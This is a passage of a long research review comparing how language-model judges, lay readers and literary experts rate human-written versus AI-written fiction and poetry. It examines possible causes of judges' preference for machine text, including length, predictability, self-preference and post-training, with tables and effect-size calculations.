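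The reversal also has limits. The human writers were imitating another author's voice, which they hadn't trained to do, while the fine-tuned model had learned from everything that author had published. In the companion paper's example, writers and models both try to write a specific passage from Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. If the training text included the original passage, the model could have retained some of Moshfegh's choices, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe its writing as non-verbatim. A 450-word excerpt is also too short to show whether a model can plot a story.

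The experiment with prompted models is more relevant to most of the judges' scores, because nearly all the models in those tests were prompted rather than fine-tuned. Future tests could use more fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning a model and generating a book's worth of text cost a median of only $81 per author.

### One story each for 1,682 readers

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested lay readers on whole stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told some readers that a person had written the story and others that an AI had, regardless of who or what had actually written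 it.

Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human-written, regardless of who wrote them. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

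Every reader received a label, so the study has no blind condition. But according to the preprint, half the readers got each label. If the split was even for both kinds of story, the labels' effects cancel out when the scores are averaged, and the preference for the AI stories can be considered alongside results from blind ratings. Like the model judges that compared versions of Queneau's bus story, the readers favored a text more when it was labeled as human-written.

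This label effect is well established in people, who rate a text lower when they learn that a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments on the effect, with 27,491 participants. In a smaller experiment, Abel and Johnson had more than 650 people read the same GPT-4 story. Those who knew it came from an AI rated it lower than those who thought the author Jason Brown had written it.

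The Villanova study's weak point is that it used only six stories, three by ChatGPT and three by humans. About 280 people read each story, so the average scores are precise, but a single human-written story that scored 18% below the rest could produce a 6% difference between the two groups. The study is good evidence that people can prefer a ChatGPT story to a human-written one, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

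Sears and Weisberg also gave 905 other readers one AI-written story and one human-written story and asked which was human-written. Readers were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did better, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

Other tests of lay readers have had mixed results. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by established authors and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate them without knowing which was which. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the AI stories received higher ratings on average from 964 voters. The voters were presumably keen fantasy readers, but they were self-selected, and eight stories is a small sample.

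*I, ChatGPT*, by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, found that 380 readers considered AI stories about as novel and entertaining as stories by students, but felt less absorbed in them. A 2024 study of more than 2,000 readers found that people were generally more transported by human-written stories, its researchers wrote in *Down To Earth*, an Indian magazine. That is the opposite of the Villanova result on nearly the same question. Newer generators or the choice of stories could explain the difference.

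Sales figures are also inconclusive evidence of what readers prefer. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which books with signs of AI writing sold fewer copies. But people buy a book before they read it, and sales also depend on its cover, price and author's reputation.

### Poems in the manner of ten poets

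Non-expert readers preferred ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of famous poets to the poets' own poems in a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh, according to Creamer's *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans*. The study used ten English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky. Readers were also more likely to judge the imitations human-written than the real poems.

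ChatGPT 3.5 was a weak model by the standards of 2024, and the experts in *Art or Artifice?* had judged GPT-3.5's stories poor. A reader who finds Chaucer or T. S. Eliot hard to follow may well prefer a clear poem on the same subject, and may assume that a machine wrote the confusing one.

In poetry, some judges have agreed with the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred human poets to models, as expert readers did, and Claude 3 Opus favoured poems from the more prestigious magazines, while lay readers leaned the other way. The second account does not easily explain these results, because a judge that simply shared ordinary taste would have had the opposite preferences. But the results come from different poems and readers, and nobody has had lay readers, experts and judges rate the same human and AI poems.

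### What each group of readers rewards

The experts and lay readers in the imitation experiment also explained their choices in two to five sentences that referred to the excerpts. Lay readers wrote mostly about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said one excerpt was "easier to follow". They mentioned emotional impact but didn't analyse how the writer achieved it. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning of the passage.

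Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the same kind of difference in the texts themselves. They took five existing collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and computed 17 measurements for each story, such as sentence length, range of topics and changes in emotional tone. They start from the idea that a reader adds up a story's features, each with a personal weight w:

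value of a story to a reader = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + … + w₁₇ × (feature 17)

To estimate what mattered to each reader, the researchers took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and subtracted one story's measurements from the other's. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict the reader's choice from those differences. It predicted the choices better than a weighted sum did, probably because features interact. For instance, a reader might enjoy long sentences only when the words are simple. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions and sorted readers with similar profiles into two groups.

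The program had no information about anyone's training, but one group was mainly lay readers and the other mainly critics and professional writers, with literature students in both. For the lay group, the important features were sentence length, grammatical depth, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. In the collection where this group often preferred AI text, the AI texts had longer sentences and more varied words, yet scored as easier to read. For the expert group, range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more. The human-written stories that experts favoured were less cheerful, changed more in tone, and had looser links in meaning between consecutive sentences.

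Marco and colleagues argue that this explains why studies disagree about whether AI fiction is now as good as human fiction. For four of the collections, they report how often readers favoured the AI text.

| Human writers | Generator | Readers | AI text favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Writing students | 12 language models | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
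| Patricio Pron, a Spanish-language novelist | GPT-4 | 6 critics and other literary experts | 13.1% |
| *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2.2% |

Further down the table, the readers are more expert, but the human writers are also more accomplished. The 2.2% in the last row could therefore reflect either the critics' taste or the quality of the *New Yorker* stories.

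The feature weights have the same problem. Pron's texts varied much more in emotional tone than GPT-4's, so variation in tone would predict the choices of anyone who preferred Pron, whatever their reason. The experts who read these texts might therefore seem to care about tone even if they don't. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. The readers' own explanations are better evidence, because both groups chose between the same kinds of excerpt. They support the same broad division, with lay readers rewarding clarity and experts rewarding voice and technique.

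### Whose taste to use as the standard

The best argument for relying on experts rather than lay readers is that experts agree with one another more. With the prompted excerpts, kappa for quality was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the lay readers. Two lay readers would have picked the same excerpt in about 55 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

Averaging over more people makes up for low agreement. If kappa is treated as the reliability r of one reader, a standard formula gives the reliability of k readers together:

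reliability of k readers = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.08, eight lay readers together reach 0.41, the same as one expert. Experts are therefore more efficient, but a large enough panel of lay readers can also give a stable verdict. Some of the disagreement among lay readers probably comes from differences in taste rather than error. One person likes a fast plot and another likes description, and the average of their ratings may not reflect anyone's taste.

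Agreement also doesn't prove that a verdict is right. The three judges of the five-sentence stories agreed more closely than the human experts did, but reached the opposite verdict. People who learned to write in similar programmes may agree because they learned the same preferences. The 28 experts in the imitation experiment were aged 25 to 35, all lived in the United States, and were nearly all MFA students or graduates. Several have since won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers, but they are a narrow sample of people who know about fiction. Other expert panels were even smaller.

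Experts may also mark a text down because they recognise it as AI writing. In the imitation experiment, experts chose a prompted excerpt less often the more confidently the detection program Pangram classed it as AI-written. The pattern was much weaker among lay readers. The share of AI excerpts that Pangram flagged fell from 97% to 3% after fine-tuning, and the experts' objections largely disappeared.

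Fine-tuning may have removed real faults from the AI writing, or it may have removed the clues that let experts recognise and penalise it. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the first explanation because clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for part of the link between detection and preference. But that part was only 16.4%, and dislike of a recognisable chatbot style could explain much of the rest. The experts in *Art or Artifice?*, however, showed little sign of such prejudice.

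Trained readers also can't always spot AI writing. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three Italian stories, two by ChatGPT and one by a person. About 16% correctly identified which were AI-written, and nearly as many mistook the AI stories for human writing and the human story for AI. In 2026, readers accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and results from a detection tool supported the accusations. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

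An expert's blind choice may also not be their final opinion of a work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and others decided that the value of writing lay in its process and intention. A blind rating leaves these out, though that isn't an error when a judge is given only the text.

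Whether a judge should match expert or lay readers depends on what its scores are for. An expert panel is the better standard for a judge meant to assess craft or train a generator for literary work, because experts can identify faults that other readers miss. For an app that writes bedtime stories, its users' reactions matter more. A judge that prefers AI text nine times out of ten would match neither group, since on prompted excerpts the experts chose the AI text about a quarter of the time and lay readers a little over half the time.

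## What might cause the gap

A feature of the writing, such as length, can produce a judge gap only if two things are true. Machine-written stories must have more of it (or less) than human-written ones, and the judge must change its score because of it. If such effects simply add up:

part of the gap due to a feature = (effect of one unit on the score) × (machine average − human average)

Suppose a judge gives 0.1 points for every extra 100 words. If the machine-written stories are 300 words longer than the human-written ones, length accounts for 0.3 points of the gap. If the stories are equally long, length accounts for none of the gap, however many points the judge gives for extra words.

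It is easy to count how often a feature appears in AI-written and human-written stories, but hard to tell from correlations how much that feature affects a judge's score, because the two kinds of story differ in many ways at once. The reliable method is to change one feature, leave the rest alone and score the stories again. Few researchers have done this with fiction.

### Length and vocabulary

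A judge may treat length and unusual words as signs of detail or effort. If so, the gap should shrink when the stories are equally long. Ismayilzada and colleagues found in a regression that the judges' scores rose with the number of different words, but the regression could not separate the effect of vocabulary from the effects of the machine-written stories' other features.

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI stories of similar length, between 2,000 and 3,000 words. It used the rubric of EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, combined into a score out of 100. The 53 stories from the *New Yorker* averaged 78.61 and the 23 by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 84.28, a judge gap of +5.67. GPT-5.2 averaged 83.80 in the main results, apparently for stories of all lengths, so matching lengths did not reduce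 the gap.

Given the published error margins, the matched gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The ten leading generators together averaged 81.88 across stories of all lengths. Their lead over the magazine is within the margin of error, but their median story had only 1,102 words, so a judge that rewarded length would have given them lower scores.

Length is a poor explanation for this gap, although the comparison has other weaknesses. The generators wrote from detailed prompts, such as one for a noir romance at Coney Island in 1937, while the magazine's writers wrote what they liked. No human readers rated the stories for overall quality.

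It also fails in a comparison between models. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A judge built from Llama and Qwen models scored each story for qualities such as empathy and engagement. It rated the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of 60 pairs. Seven students of English and psychology gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of their votes.

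The judge favoured the reasoning model whether its stories were shorter or longer. GPT-5's stories were on average 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's and had a slightly less varied vocabulary, while DeepSeek-R1's were 95 words longer than DeepSeek-V3's. The judge tended to give higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, but it still chose R1's story over V3's in 19 of 20 pairs, even though the two models' sentences were almost equal in length.

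### Clean grammar and a finished plot

People misspell words and abandon subplots, while language models seldom misspell anything. A judge can spot such faults easily and may give them too much weight. If this explains the gap, it should be widest when the human stories are unedited amateur work and mostly disappear when they are professionally edited.

The gap persists when the human writing has been professionally edited. GPT-4o strongly preferred AI imitations to published *New Yorker* paragraphs, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored GPT-5.2's fiction above complete stories from the same magazine. Copy-editing errors can't explain much of either result, but they could still lower the scores of Reddit stories. A simple test would be to correct only the spelling and punctuation and have the judge score the stories again, but nobody appears to have done this.

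A finished plot is harder to define, but Sui and colleagues measured something close to it by testing how predictable a story's ending is. After each sentence, a language model predicted the ending 100 times, and a second model checked the predictions against the actual ending. In the last fifth of the *New Yorker* stories, 61% of the predictions were still wrong, compared with 22% for stories by the leading generators. Machine-written stories therefore tend to end as a reader of the first four-fifths would expect, and a judge might reward that as good construction.

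The researchers then built a system that planned stories in more detail and specified what to withhold from the reader. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the generator, the share of wrong late predictions rose from 14% to 34%. The system also reached the top score on the EQ-Bench leaderboard despite its less predictable endings. That counts against the idea that the judge mainly rewards tidy endings, although better planning may have improved the stories in other ways that offset a penalty for those endings.

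### Predictable text

Judges may give higher marks to text with low perplexity, which would favour machine-written stories because generators usually pick likely words. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that nearly all the models they tested favoured the response with lower perplexity, whoever had written it.

The relationship between perplexity and judges' preferences may be modest. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which means that difference accounts for about 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. Neither experiment used fiction. For stories, the negative correlations that Tutone and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

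The comparison of reasoning models is evidence against the idea that judges prefer AI-written fiction because it is more predictable. In all 60 pairs, the reasoning model's story was less predictable, with a higher perplexity when measured by one of the models that made up the judge. GPT-5's stories averaged 16.3 and GPT-4o's 9.5. A judge that chose mainly for predictability would have picked the other model's story nearly every time. All the stories were machine-written, though, so predictability might still matter when one of the two stories is by a human.

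### Following two model families through training

Post-training might teach a model both to write predictably and to reward predictable writing. A judge trained this way would give the generator's fiction high scores because the two share the same habits, and a generator that learned to write more originally would not score higher. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by measuring how post-training changed both writing and judging in the same models.

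The study used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The first copy is the base model. The second has also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The third has also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 has a fourth copy, trained further with rewards for correct answers to checkable problems. Each of the seven copies wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

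The researchers measured predictability with a surprise score, the natural logarithm of perplexity. A lower score means a more predictable story. They put the writing prompt before the story when computing the score, because the first few words of any text are hard to predict without one. Without the prompt, the one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2, about three times the average for the base models' stories.

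The stories became more predictable after training. Each family's stories were scored for surprise using the other family's base model. After training, OLMo-2's stories were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising than those from its own base model, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25% less surprising. SFT alone lowered Zephyr's surprise score from 2.105 to 1.581, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9.

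Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, so no judge read its own family's work. The two stories in a pair came from different stages of training. The researchers fitted this equation to each judge's choices:

probability of choosing X = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (log length of X − log length of Y)

The slope b measures how predictability affects the judge's choice when length is held fixed. If b is negative, the judge tends to choose the more predictable story. If training produced that preference, b should become more negative from one training stage to the next.

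| Judge | b for "better" (95% interval) | b for "more creative" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) | −0.096 (−0.18 to −0.02) |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 (−0.11 to +0.01) | −0.058 (−0.16 to +0.03) |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 (−0.16 to +0.03) | −0.051 (−0.19 to +0.07) |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 (−0.18 to +0.03) | −0.054 (−0.21 to +0.08) |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 (−0.01 to +0.06) | +0.040 (−0.01 to +0.10) |
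| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 (−0.02 to +0.08) | +0.052 (0.00 to +0.11) |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | +0.076 (−0.03 to +0.20) | +0.120 (+0.03 to +0.24) |

The "better" column is more trustworthy because, when asked which was better, every judge could distinguish a story from a version with its words scrambled. In that column, OLMo-2's slope hardly changes, and Zephyr's moves away from predictable stories.

The two stories in the average pair that OLMo-2 judged differed in surprise by 0.40. For such a pair, the base model's slope raised its chance of choosing the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points (0.057 × 0.40), and the final model's slope raised its chance by about 2.8 points. That half-point increase is negligible, but ten prompts are a small sample, so the true increase could be larger. Its upper bound is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with unusually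 large differences in surprise.

Training may change a model's writing so much more than its judgments because the two tasks use the model differently. Post-training shifts which words the model is likely to produce in a story, whereas a judge in this experiment only had to produce A or B. A model can learn to write familiar prose without learning to choose it when someone else wrote it. The paper offers no tested explanation.

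Training had clearer effects on how the judges responded to story length and order. When asked which story was more creative, both families favoured the longer one more strongly after training. When asked which was better, Zephyr also favoured the longer story more strongly (c rose from +0.071 to +0.175), while OLMo-2 favoured the shorter one more strongly (c fell from −0.069 to −0.158). With natural logarithms, Zephyr's final slope gives a story twice as long as its rival an advantage of about 12 points, and OLMo-2's gives it a disadvantage of about 11. In both families, the final judges' choices about creativity also depended more on which story came first.

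The experiment contains no human-written stories, so it can't measure the gap between judges' ratings of AI and human fiction. It only limits how much training could have increased a judge's preference for predictable text in these two model families. Even the sign of the slope, b, is uncertain, because models from later training stages write more predictably, and a judge that preferred their stories for any reason would seem to prefer predictability. Controlling for training stage on the longer stories changed the slope for OLMo-2's final judge from slightly negative to +0.011.

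At a slope of −0.069, a story would need about a quarter of the other story's perplexity to raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 60%. At −0.18, the far end of the interval, a little under three-fifths would be enough. Predictability could matter more if human stories are much less predictable than anything these models wrote, or if larger judges have steeper slopes.

### When the unpredictable story is worse

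Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried three ways to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They generated all the stories with Zephyr's final model.

When asked for an improbable story, the model wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, but these stories were no harder to predict. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable, but some were incoherent. In one, a map shows a river, in the next line the river has been gone for centuries, and a character then asks why it is missing from the map. The third method was to pick pairs of stories that happened to differ in predictability. In the four pairs that differed most, two of the less predictable stories scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence.

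The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable story in six. With so few pairs and no outside raters, this is weak evidence about fiction in general. But it shows that when a judge rates unpredictable text lower, the reason may be that the text is incoherent rather than that the judge is biased. The researchers did not run a judge on these pairs. They suggest using human-written stories with human quality ratings, since a good author's writing can be hard to predict and still make sense.

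### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above text that people consider equally good. Fine-tuning changed how well models recognised their own writing, and their self-preference rose or fell in proportion. Wataoka and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A model's own text is predictable to that model (it has low perplexity), so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

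Newer work suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. Self-preference remained clear on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference) but almost vanished on health questions (1.03). *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a strong model may be right to always prefer its own answer to a weak model's.

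If self-preference explained the gap, a model would rate its own stories above human-written ones, but not stories from another model family. But the Llama judge used by Tutone and colleagues preferred stories by five generators to human-written ones, and none of the five was from its own family. Claude Sonnet 4 scored GPT-5.2's stories above the *New Yorker* stories, and above those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

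GPT-4o's choices between authors' text and imitations give a rough estimate of how much self-preference contributes to the gap. Even if GPT-4o always chose its own imitations over the author's text, it must have chosen Claude's at least 85% of the time, which is 35 points above an even split. Self-preference can therefore account for a difference of at most 15 points between its own imitations and Claude's.

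Research outside fiction has produced similar results. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured machine-written product descriptions and paper abstracts, although people chose the human-written product descriptions about two-thirds of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of that experiment, reports that the models shared this preference and showed no detectable extra preference for their own text.

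Judges from different model families may share preferences because the families write in a similar style. In the experiment with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, training tended to make the same stories more familiar to the fully trained models of both families, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. A judge may therefore find another family's prose almost as familiar as its own. Different families may also have learned from overlapping data, so testing a judge on another family's text rules out only a preference for the judge's own text.

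### Better machine writing

The gap may also exist because the machine-written stories are better. If so, it should grow as generators improve, and it has. In Chiang and Lee's study, the judges that showed a clear preference favoured human-written stories over GPT-2's, while later judges usually favoured newer models' stories over similar human ones.

If the gap exists because generators have improved, human readers should also prefer the machine-written stories by about as much as the judge does. Lay readers have often preferred them, but less strongly. Experts tended to prefer the human-written stories unless the generator had been fine-tuned. Improvement can therefore explain why the judge came to rate machine-written stories higher, but not why its preference is so much stronger than readers'.

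Part of that excess may come from how consistent judges are. The judge scored DeepSeek-R1's stories an average of only 0.21 points above DeepSeek-V3's on a five-point scale, but R1's story won 95% of the pairs because the small lead appeared almost every time. Any two of the seven students made the same overall choice in only 52% of cases, and R1 got 43% of their votes. When readers' tastes differ, their combined votes move towards 50%, even if each reader has strong opinions. A judge with one fixed taste has no opposing votes to offset its own, so a 95% share is evidence of a steady preference, which may be slight.

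However, consistency can't reverse a preference. If a judge picks the machine-written story in nearly every pair and experts usually pick the human one, the judge must be responding to something the experts value less or dislike.

### Rewriting the stories or the instructions

If human stories scored as high as AI-written ones after a model paraphrased them, the wording would be responsible for the gap, not the plot. No such test on fiction has turned up, and tests on other kinds of writing have conflicting results. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave human-written research papers higher scores after a model polished them paragraph by paragraph. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), rewriting documents with a model did not raise judges' scores for relevance to a search. The results may differ because the second study measured relevance, and rewording a document shouldn't change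 what it is about.

Paraphrasing a story would also change too many things at once to show which one causes the gap. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite personal narratives and tracked 13 markers of style, including vocabulary and informal language. Every model moved all 13 in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for a rewrite, not an improvement. A useful experiment would need several versions of each human story, perhaps one with corrected spelling, one with simpler sentences and one fully paraphrased. People would also need to rate each version, in case the changes improve it.

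Changing the judge's instructions has had the largest measured effect on fiction. Adding five worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt reduced its preference for imitations of *New Yorker* authors from 92.5% to 60.5%, removing about three-quarters of the excess over an even split. The examples may have taught it what good prose looks like or only how to recognise machine-written prose, and the result doesn't show which.

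Changing one word of the question can change which stories a judge prefers. OLMo-2's final judge favoured shorter stories when asked which was better and longer ones when asked which was more creative. A preference that seems to be a fixed trait of the model may therefore depend on the question, and an explanation for the gap under one prompt may not hold under another.

Some plausible causes have not been tested directly. Judges may reward characters who state their feelings, as the model's narrator did in the restaurant scene that one judge preferred to Annie Ernaux's. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* leaves out emotional explicitness and narrative polish because no standard program measures them, and using a language model to measure them would raise the same doubts about judges. Human editors could test the idea by removing stated feelings from machine-written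 stories and adding them to human-written ones, then checking whether the judge's scores fell for the machine-written stories and rose for the human-written ones.

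## How large and how consistent the gap is

The gap between model judges' ratings of AI-written and human-written texts ranges from about +2.8 standard deviations for five-sentence stories to about −1.9 for poems, where the judge preferred the human writers. Changing the judge or the model that wrote the AI texts can reverse the preference even when the human-written texts stay the same, so no single figure describes model judges in general.

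People and language-model judges rated the same texts in seven of the thirteen experiments compared below. In two of the seven, the judges favoured machine-written stories clearly more than people did, and in a third the judge did so for one of eight systems. In a fourth, people favoured the machine-written texts more than the judges did. Haverals and Martin (2025) report in *The human-authorship halo*, a later version of their paper on Queneau's bus story, that people in this experiment chose GPT-4's unlabelled versions 55.3% of the time and the judges 49.4%.

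### The experiments side by side

Numbers with a plus or minus sign are standardised differences, except where the table gives points on the original scale. A positive number means the machine-written texts scored higher. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the machine-written text.

| Study and texts | Human baseline | Judges | Judge gap (scores) | Judge's choice (pairs) | Readers | Pattern |
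|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Lee: stories by GPT-2 | Reddit users | ChatGPT; text-davinci-003 | −1.1; −0.4 | | Teachers: −1.0 | Agreement |
| Orwig and colleagues: very short stories | Average writers | GPT-4 | Not significant | | Lay: not significant | Agreement |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues: five-sentence stories | Paid amateurs | Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, averaged | +2.8 | | Experts: −1.9; lay: +1.5 | Reversal (experts), exaggeration (lay) |
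| Haim and colleagues: four to six sentences | Paid amateurs | GPT-3.5; Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Positive, no means | | None | Unknown |
| Chhun and colleagues: stories by newer open models | Reddit users | StableBeluga-13B; Mistral-7B | +0.55; +0.43 points | | None | Unknown |
| Tutone and colleagues: stories by leading models | Reddit users | Llama-3.3-70B | +0.7 | | Mixed group: +0.2 | Exaggeration |
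| Sui and colleagues: stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words | *New Yorker* authors | Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.7 points out of 100 | | None | Unknown |
| Lin and colleagues: chapters of Chinese web novels | Popular novelists | DeepSeek-V3 | Best generators near the top percentile | | None | Unknown |
| *POEMetric*: poems in fixed forms | Published poets | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.2 points | | Experts: −1.3 points | Agreement |
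| Chakrabarty and colleagues: paragraphs | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-4o; o1; DeepSeek-R1; o3 | | 92.5%; 74.2%; 68.5%; 32.3% | None | Unknown |
| Huot and colleagues: stories of about 1,400 words | Workshop writers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | | Humans level with one system, ahead of the rest | Experts: humans ahead of all eight | Agreement, except for one system |
| Damani and colleagues: stories by a small model | Upvoted Reddit stories | GPT-5.5 | | 2 to 22% | None | Unknown |
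| Haverals and Martin: versions of one bus story | Queneau, translated | 13 models | | 49.4% | Lay: 55.3% | Close to agreement |

None of the thirteen clearly shows the fourth pattern, in which judges give everything high marks. The judges in *Art or Artifice?* may have done so, but the judge gap in that paper is unknown.

Brief summaries of this research can be misleading. Both judges in the study by Chhun and colleagues scored all five newer generators higher than the average writers, but Marco and colleagues list the result as a tie in their table of earlier studies.

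### The arithmetic for five-sentence stories

The formula for the standardised difference, with the spread averaged over both sources, is:

d = (machine mean − human mean) / √((machine SD² + human SD²) / 2)

SD is the standard deviation. For creativity, the three judges gave the machine-written stories a mean of 4.26 (SD 0.64) and the human-written ones 2.41 (SD 0.70):

d = 1.85 / √((0.64² + 0.70²) / 2) = 1.85 / 0.67 = 2.8

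If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked machine-written story would outscore a human-written one about 97% of the time. For the experts, the same calculation gives −1.25 / 0.67 = −1.9, and the machine-written story would score higher only about 10% of the time.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also collected scores for originality, surprise and effectiveness, which give similar results.

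| Question | Judges | Lay readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | +2.8 | +1.5 | −1.9 |
| Originality | +2.6 | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| Surprise | +2.2 | +0.9 | −2.0 |
| Effectiveness | +2.3 | +0.8 | −2.4 |

The judges' scores on the four questions correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.99, so the judges in effect gave one mark four times, and these rows are not four independent confirmations. The correlations were a little lower for the experts (0.83 to 0.89) and lowest for the lay readers (0.64 to 0.74). That may be why the lay readers' preference nearly halves between creativity and effectiveness, while the judges' falls by less than a fifth.

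### The arithmetic for Reddit stories

Tutone and colleagues published standard errors instead of standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts, so with 100 texts from each source, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error. For the judge's novelty scores, the standard errors of 0.11 and 0.04 give standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.4. Dividing the 0.70-point gap by the pooled standard deviation of 0.83 gives a d of about +0.85. For overall creativity, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0, and dividing the 0.10-point gap by the pooled 0.28 gives a d of about +0.35.

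Averaged over the eleven dimensions, d is about +0.70 for the judge and +0.17 for the readers. The raw gaps are +0.40 and +0.14, so the judge's preference is about three times the readers' in raw points and four times in standard deviations. If the researchers computed the readers' standard errors over the 441 evaluations rather than the 200 stories, the readers' average d would be nearer +0.1.

After standardising, the judge's gap is also larger than the readers' on the two dimensions where its raw gap was not. On overall creativity, the raw gaps were almost equal, but d is 0.35 for the judge and 0.12 for the readers. On elaboration, the readers' raw gap was more than twice the judge's, but d is 0.50 for the judge and 0.41 for the readers. By this measure, the judge favoured the machine-written stories more than the readers did on every dimension.

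### How averaging inflates the figures

The +2.8 for five-sentence stories describes the average of three judges, which varies less than a single judge's scores:

spread of the average = spread of one rater × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between any two of them within one source. Ismayilzada and colleagues give agreement only for both sources combined, and they don't specify whether it describes a single rater or the group's average. Taking the middle of each published range and trying both readings gives approximate values for one rater:

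| Rater | d for the group | d for one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge (three averaged) | +2.8 | +2.2 to +2.5 |
| Expert (two averaged) | −1.9 | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Lay reader (median of five) | +1.5 | +0.8 to +1.1 |

The correction is largest for lay readers, because combining five noisy ratings removes the most noise. After it, one judge's preference is more than twice as strong as one lay reader's, compared with less than twice as strong in the group figures. This estimate is rough because it treats the lay readers' median as a mean.

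The paper doesn't break down the +1.85 raw gap by judge, so the average could hide disagreement among the three. But if one judge had scored both sources equally, the other two would have needed gaps averaging nearly 2.8 points, and the three would have agreed less closely than the paper reports. So Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 probably all preferred the machine-written stories, though not necessarily to the same degree.

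### How the ceiling distorts d

When every machine-written story gets a 5, their standard deviation is zero, and d behaves oddly. Suppose a proportion p of the human-written stories each lose the same number of marks, m, and the rest also get a 5. The gap is then p × m, and the standard deviation of the human-written stories' scores is m × √(p × (1 − p)). Putting both into the formula for d, m cancels:

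d = √(2p / (1 − p))

In this situation, d depends only on how many human-written stories lost marks, not on whether they all dropped to 4 or all dropped to 1. If 8 stories in 100 were marked down, d would be about 0.42, close to the 0.35 for overall creativity. If 25 were, d would be 0.82, about the same as for the dimension the researchers called "value".

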